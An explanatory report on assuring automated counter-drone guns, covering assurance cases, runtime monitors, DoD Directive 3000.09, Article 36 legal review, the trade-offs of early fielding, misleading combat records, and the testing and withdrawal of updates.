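Limits on area, time and shots reduce the damage from faults that testers missed, but someone still has to decide whether to field a battery that may contain such faults. The evidence may include trial logs, recognition scores, red-team reports, simulations and crew tests. Each covers different conditions, and no formula combines them into a single answer.

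### Building an assurance case

Engineers can organise the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. They start with one overall claim and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense also recommends listing "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

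Suppose an automated gun is on the north side of a base. The overall claim, with invented figures, is that the gun will stop at least 90% of single drones flying at up to 40 metres per second and fire on no more than 1 in 1,000 friendly drones within range. The claim applies until 30 June, in daylight, with visibility above 3 kilometres, wind below 12 metres per second and an operator who can veto each shot.

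| Part of the claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The gun stops attackers | 59 successes in 61 live runs | No target flew faster than 30 m/s |
| It spares friendly drones | No shots in 3,000 simulated friendly flights | The simulated tracks bypassed the radar |
| The operator can stop it | 29 vetoes in time out of 29 attempts | All the crews were rested |
| Rounds that miss land safely | Measurements on a range in winds up to 8 m/s | No data for stronger winds |
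| The base gets the version that passed | Matching software and settings | A technician can change the firing threshold on site |

The owners can close some gaps by narrowing the claim. They can limit it to drones flying at up to 30 metres per second, lock the gun when the wind exceeds 8 metres per second, and shorten the crews' shifts. They can also keep the threshold fixed. The gap in the evidence on friendly drones is harder to close. Forty live flights without a wrong shot would show only that the rate of wrong shots is probably below 7%, so radar errors missing from the simulation could still cause one.

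A named person has to accept that risk in writing, for a stated period. The base commander can reasonably accept it for the base's own drones, but a higher authority should decide if the danger extends to civilian aircraft. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the White House's 2026 memorandum on AI in national security makes the military chain of command accountable, not external regulators. That makes clear who has to answer for a mistake. But a commander who expects an attack tonight has a strong reason to accept the risk, so someone independent should write the objections, and the commander should have to answer them.

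An assurance case can also create unwarranted confidence. If each of five tests has a 5% chance of passing a false claim, the chance of at least one wrong pass could be as high as 25%. The guidebook acknowledges that confidence in a whole case is difficult to calculate. A worse problem arises when the writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

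### Runtime assurance, and why no fallback is always safe

Engineers can reduce some of the remaining risk with runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor overrides the system when it is about to exceed set limits. The monitor should be much simpler than the software it checks, with fixed rules that engineers can test thoroughly. The laser's automatic shut-off at White Sands worked this way.

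For the gun, the monitor might read the barrel's direction and the age of the data on friendly positions, and compare them with its limits many times a second. If the barrel is about to enter a corridor for returning drones, or the position data is more than 10 seconds old, the monitor cuts the firing circuit and warns the operator. The gun then switches to a fallback, such as holding fire. The monitor logs the event and returns control only after the readings are back within limits and the operator agrees.

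The monitor has to act early because stopping takes time. Suppose the barrel swings at up to 60 degrees per second, the monitor checks its direction every 0.05 seconds, and the firing circuit takes another 0.05 seconds to cut out. The barrel could travel this far while still firing:

60 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 6 degrees

The monitor must therefore stop the gun 6 degrees before either edge of the corridor, so a 10-degree corridor becomes a 22-degree gap in the defence, about 390 metres wide at 1 kilometre.

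Choosing the fallback is harder. An unmanned aircraft that leaves its limits can often circle or land, but a counter-drone gun must either hold fire and let attackers through or keep firing and endanger friendly aircraft.

The right fallback for a fault can depend on how many friendly and hostile drones are in the air. Suppose the link that carries friendly positions fails, and the owners consider a wrong shot nine times as bad as letting an attacker through. Under the earlier firing rule, the gun should fire only if the chance that its target is hostile exceeds 90%. On an ordinary day with 40 friendly drones and two attackers, an unidentified drone has about a 5% chance of being hostile, so the gun should hold fire. In a raid by 12 drones with only one friendly drone in the air, the chance is about 92%, so the gun should fire.

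A commander can choose the fallback in advance for quiet periods and for raids, but the setting will be wrong when a surprise attack starts. Asking the operator works only if there is time for an answer. The gun could also switch to a narrower firing rule. For example, if no friendly drone at the base can exceed 60 metres per second, the gun could keep engaging drones that fly towards the base faster than that. The rule would have to exclude crewed aircraft, and the gun would still not engage slower attackers.

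An enemy may also learn to trip the monitor. Accidental trips lasting 30 seconds every hour would put the gun out of action for less than 1% of the time, and few attackers would benefit, but if jamming the link trips the monitor, every attacker can arrive while the gun is holding fire. Testers should report how often the monitor trips under deliberate interference as well as in normal use. The monitor also needs its own source of information, because it can't correct the label on a friendly drone wrongly labelled hostile if it relies on that same label.

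### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. For a gun defending against a mass drone attack, either response may let a drone through.

These rules come from the January 2023 version of the directive. The White House allowed 90 days for an update, until 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. Anyone preparing an assurance case should check the date of the directive they are using, since a yearly review could change its requirements while a weapon is being developed.

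The 2023 version of US DoD Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

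Many counter-drone guns don't need the senior reviews. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage objects rather than people and are used for local defence of a crewed base or vehicle. The incoming attack must be either "time-critical", meaning too sudden for normal approval, or a "saturation" attack, with too many targets for people to handle one by one. The exemption would cover the gun on the north side of the base, but not a gun whose firing nobody could veto. An interceptor searching 20 kilometres away would be hard to describe as local defence.

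This exemption makes sense for a warship's gun firing at missiles a few seconds away, a type of weapon navies have used since about 1980. The exemption is less reassuring at a base where friendly drones fly all day and look much like the attackers. It also relies on supervision, which offers little protection when the supervisor has no time to veto an attack.

Weapons exempt from senior review must still be tested. The directive requires developmental and operational tests, repeated cyber tests, and analysis of unexpected behaviour. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. Software changes made after the first operational tests must not weaken critical safety features, according to the policy excerpt in the Department of Defense's guidebook.

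The directive requires separate tests for each new or revised operating state, such as standby, firing with approval or firing automatically. The Pentagon's operational test office directs these tests and may require a new operational test of the whole system if an update changes how the weapon moves from one state to another. The Patriot battery that fired as soon as its operator switched it from standby to ready shows why these transitions matter.

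Retraining a recognition model can change which drones the gun fires at without adding an operating state or altering any ordinary code. The directive's broader duty to check any change would still cover retraining, but an organisation that looked only for new operating states could miss it.

Critics disagree about how much of the policy needs changing. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Just Security argues for tighter definitions instead of an overhaul. Tighter definitions would help officials decide which reviews apply to the gun, but officials would still need evidence that it does not fire on friendly drones.

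### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, separately requires states that have joined the protocol to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine and most European states are parties. The United States has not ratified the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy.

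Legal reviewers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. A gun that shoots down unmanned drones raises few questions about suffering, but it raises harder ones about aircraft with people aboard and about where bullets and wreckage fall. Lawyers need test data to answer these, so the review depends on the same tests as the assurance case. If testers have measured falling rounds only in light wind, the lawyer has no basis for approving use in a gale.

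Article 36 review covers the weapon and its expected uses, but approval does not make every later shot lawful. Commanders must still distinguish military targets from civilian ones, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A gun approved for an isolated depot could therefore be lawful to use there but not beside a busy civilian airport.

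The article does not require governments to publish their reviews or use an outside reviewer, so the public seldom learns what evidence a government considered. It also sets no minimum test score for weapons. A 2023 political declaration on military AI calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life and a way to switch off systems that misbehave, but it is not legally binding. Fifty-eight nations had endorsed it by September 2025, but Russia and China have not.

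### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge their operational tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said that a review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the leading Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that a staff that small could not properly oversee critical programmes.

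The cut matters for automated defences because much of the retesting in Directive 3000.09 happens only "as directed by the DOT&E". If a gun's software changes every month, the office could have to decide 12 times a year whether to retest it. A smaller office may have to let some updates pass without examining them closely. The harm would be hard to measure, because nobody can count the faults that a cancelled test would have found.

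Since then, responsibility for testing autonomous weapons has begun to shift. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September 2026 Pentagon plan for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Under the plan, a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee's defence bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority, but the provision may not become law.

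Combining these jobs could shorten the time between finding a fault in the field and testing the repair, but the people who want a weapon in service may then also judge whether it is ready. Outside reviewers could reduce this conflict of interest if they had access to the raw logs and could publish their disagreement, at least in classified form.

### Whether to field early or finish testing first

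Supporters of early fielding argue that enemies change their drones faster than armies can complete a long trial. Sofia and colleagues describe a mismatch between hardware, which armies buy over decades, and software, which may need to change within days. They cite field experience in Ukraine as evidence that fast software changes can influence battlefield results within months. This evidence supports frequent updates, but it doesn't show that skipping independent tests made the updates work better.

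Ukraine has made combat trials part of how it buys weapons. Its defence-technology agency, Brave1, started a programme called Test in Ukraine in 2025. Foreign companies can send equipment and train soldiers online, then receive reports on how the equipment performed at the front. These trials expose equipment to real jamming, bad weather and an enemy who adapts, which no test range fully reproduces. But a company may advertise the favourable reports and not publish the others.

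The Pentagon will also use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, according to a letter from Project Agincourt's leaders quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told officials to grant interim approval to counter-drone systems when tests suggest low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information.

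The memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise compromises to safety, according to the department's announcement, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. But it changes officials' incentives, because they must explain in writing why they refuse a request, while published descriptions of the memo mention no such duty when they approve one.

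Under the corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force, which also coordinates counter-drone purchases. Recording the risk of delay is sensible because an undefended base is dangerous. An untested gun is dangerous too, so officials should record the risk of approval in the same detail.

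Whether to field new software immediately or wait for an independent trial depends on the number of attackers and friendly aircraft. Suppose the software would raise the share of attackers stopped from 60% to 80%, but the trial would take 60 days. A base with two attackers a day would let through 24 more drones while it waited (120 × 0.2). But suppose the software also has an undiscovered fault that makes it fire on 1 in 100 friendly drones instead of 1 in 1,000. With 20 friendly flights a day, software fielded immediately would fire on about 11 more friendly drones in those 60 days (1,200 × 0.009). Fielding it immediately is then better only if firing on a friendly drone is less than about 2.2 times as bad as letting an attacker through.

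At the front, with 200 attackers and 200 friendly flights a day, waiting would let through 2,400 more attackers, while a system fielded immediately would shoot down about 108 friendly drones. Immediate fielding would be better unless shooting down a friendly drone were more than 22 times as bad as letting an attacker through.

Armies can test whether the system fires on friendly drones without running a 60-day trial. If the software fires on 1 in 100 friendly drones, 300 independent simulated flights have a 95% chance of exposing the fault, and a crew could run them in a few days. Armies should do this test before fielding the system, so that they don't first discover the fault in combat, and should also check that the operator can stop the gun. They can then learn more about how well it works against attackers by using it at a few sites under an approval that expires.

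### Why combat records mislead

A battery's own log is an incomplete record to learn from in combat because it leaves out drones that the battery never detected. If 100 drones attack and the battery detects 70 and shoots down 56, its log will show a success rate of 80% (56/70), but the true rate is 56%. People will notice drones that get through and hit something, but a reconnaissance drone may film the base and leave without anyone knowing.

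Double-counting can inflate the record further. If a neighbouring interceptor team also claims 10 of the same 56 drones, headquarters receives 66 claims for 70 detected attackers, an apparent success rate of 94%. On 15 September 1940, during the Battle of Britain, the Royal Air Force claimed to have shot down 185 German aircraft, about three times Germany's actual losses, partly because several pilots often fired at the same aircraft.

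Analysts must also decide what counts as a success. Ukraine's air force has reported drones shot down and drones suppressed by jamming as one total. This total is a reasonable summary of how many attackers were stopped, but it can't show how well a gun works. A drone that ran out of power may also be mistaken for one that was jammed.

Video can help confirm hits, and Ukraine gives drone units points for hits confirmed on camera, which they can exchange for equipment. But this gives crews a reason to film hits but not misses, and even good footage may show only an explosion near the target. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that Patriot had succeeded against 70% of the Iraqi missiles it engaged over Saudi Arabia and 40% of those over Israel. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the strongest evidence supported a successful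 hit on the warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The Army had not collected enough data to tell whether the others had failed.

Comparisons between versions are unreliable too, because commanders don't assign equipment at random. Suppose an army sends its new software to the places with the worst weather:

| | Clear weather | Bad weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 162 of 180 stopped (90%) | 8 of 20 stopped (40%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
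| New software | 38 of 40 stopped (95%) | 80 of 160 stopped (50%) | 118 of 200 (59%) |

The new version does better in both kinds of weather but looks much worse overall. Analysts can correct for weather if the log records it, but they may not know about a difference in enemy tactics or crew fatigue. Where two versions seem equally safe, randomly assigning them to similar batteries would give a fairer comparison.

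A second set of sensors can help to estimate the number of unseen attackers. Suppose the radar logs 70 drones, a separate microphone network logs 60, and 50 appear in both logs. If the two miss drones independently, the estimated total is:

70 × 60 / 50 = 84

The two logs list 80 different drones, and an estimated four more escaped both. In this example, 100 drones actually attacked, so 20 escaped both. The estimate is too low because small drones at long range are hard to detect with either radar or microphones. Analysts should also search for wreckage and impact sites, and treat the estimate as a minimum when the sensors share a weakness.

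### Testing each update

An update can fix a fault that soldiers reported and introduce another, so engineers should first rerun a fixed set of old cases, including every earlier failure, and compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old version labels 940 of 1,000 recordings correctly and the new one labels 955 correctly. The new version may have corrected 40 mistakes and made 25 new ones. If 20 of the new mistakes are friendly drones labelled as hostile, the new version is more dangerous despite its higher score.

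The fixed set becomes less useful as engineers adjust the software to pass it, so they also need new recordings that nobody used in development, including some of the enemy's latest drones. Running the old and new versions on both sets helps to find the cause of a decline. If the old version still scores 94% on the fixed set but only 85% on the new recordings, conditions have probably changed. If only the new version does badly on the fixed set, the update probably caused the decline.

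Engineers can reduce retesting by isolating critical software from the rest. A change to a menu's colour then needs only a short test instead of the full one required for a change to the firing rules. The guidebook recommends this approach but warns that it takes time and money to set up. The critical software includes the recognition model and, as the Gettysburg's crew discovered, any display that shows the operator which drones are friendly.

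Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Development teams must also record the models, versions and important datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records would help investigators trace faults. The finished gun still needs testing, because a reviewer can approve code that looks correct but fails with real sensor data.

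Before release, the new version can run in "shadow mode", in which it receives live sensor data but can't control the gun. Engineers compare its decisions with those of the version in use. In a week at the depot, it would process about 7,000 harmless tracks but only 14 attacking drones, so the test would give good evidence about false alarms but weak evidence about missed drones. The army can then release the update to a few batteries first, so that a fault doesn't affect the whole fleet at once.

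### Watching for decline and deciding when to withdraw

A defence can perform worse even when its software hasn't changed, because the enemy, the season or the local air traffic has. A rise in false alarms is fairly easy to spot. If the depot normally has 10 a day and they occur independently, chance alone will produce more than 20 on only about one day in 600. A day with more than 20 is therefore a good reason to investigate, although a passing flock of birds could also be the cause.

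Missed attackers are harder to monitor because they may leave no record. The owners can fly unarmed test drones at unannounced times, with the defence's weapons disconnected. Suppose they investigate whenever the defence misses at least two drones in a set of five. A defence that recognises and engages 90% of drones in time would trigger an investigation in 8% of sets, while one that had fallen to 60% would do so in 66%. Daily flights would complete a set in five days, but weekly flights would take more than a month.

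The owners should agree on the triggers before release, when nobody yet has to defend a decision to keep the gun running. For the base, they might choose these:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| The gun fires on a friendly or civilian aircraft | A person must approve every shot at all sites with that version | Investigators find the cause and testers confirm the repair |
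| Two of five test drones get through | Return to the previous version if it still works against current drones | The repaired version passes old and new cases |
| More than 20 wrong alarms in a day | Check the sensors and require approval for each shot | Alarms return to normal or the cause is known |
| The runtime monitor stops working | Disable automatic fire | The monitor passes its own test |
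| The enemy introduces a new type of drone | Test recordings of it within two days | Results meet the original requirement, or the owners narrow the claim |

Crews should practise firing with human approval and reinstalling the previous version, because a fallback that nobody has tried may fail during a raid. The previous version may contain the weakness that led to the update. If so, the commander may have to move aircraft, add another kind of defence or accept that more weapons will get through until engineers finish the repair.

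The person who accepted the original risk should receive every trigger report, and the officer on duty should be able to suspend automatic fire without that person's permission. Restoring automatic fire should require the agreement of someone outside both the unit and the supplier. The red team should also test whether an enemy could set off the triggers on purpose.
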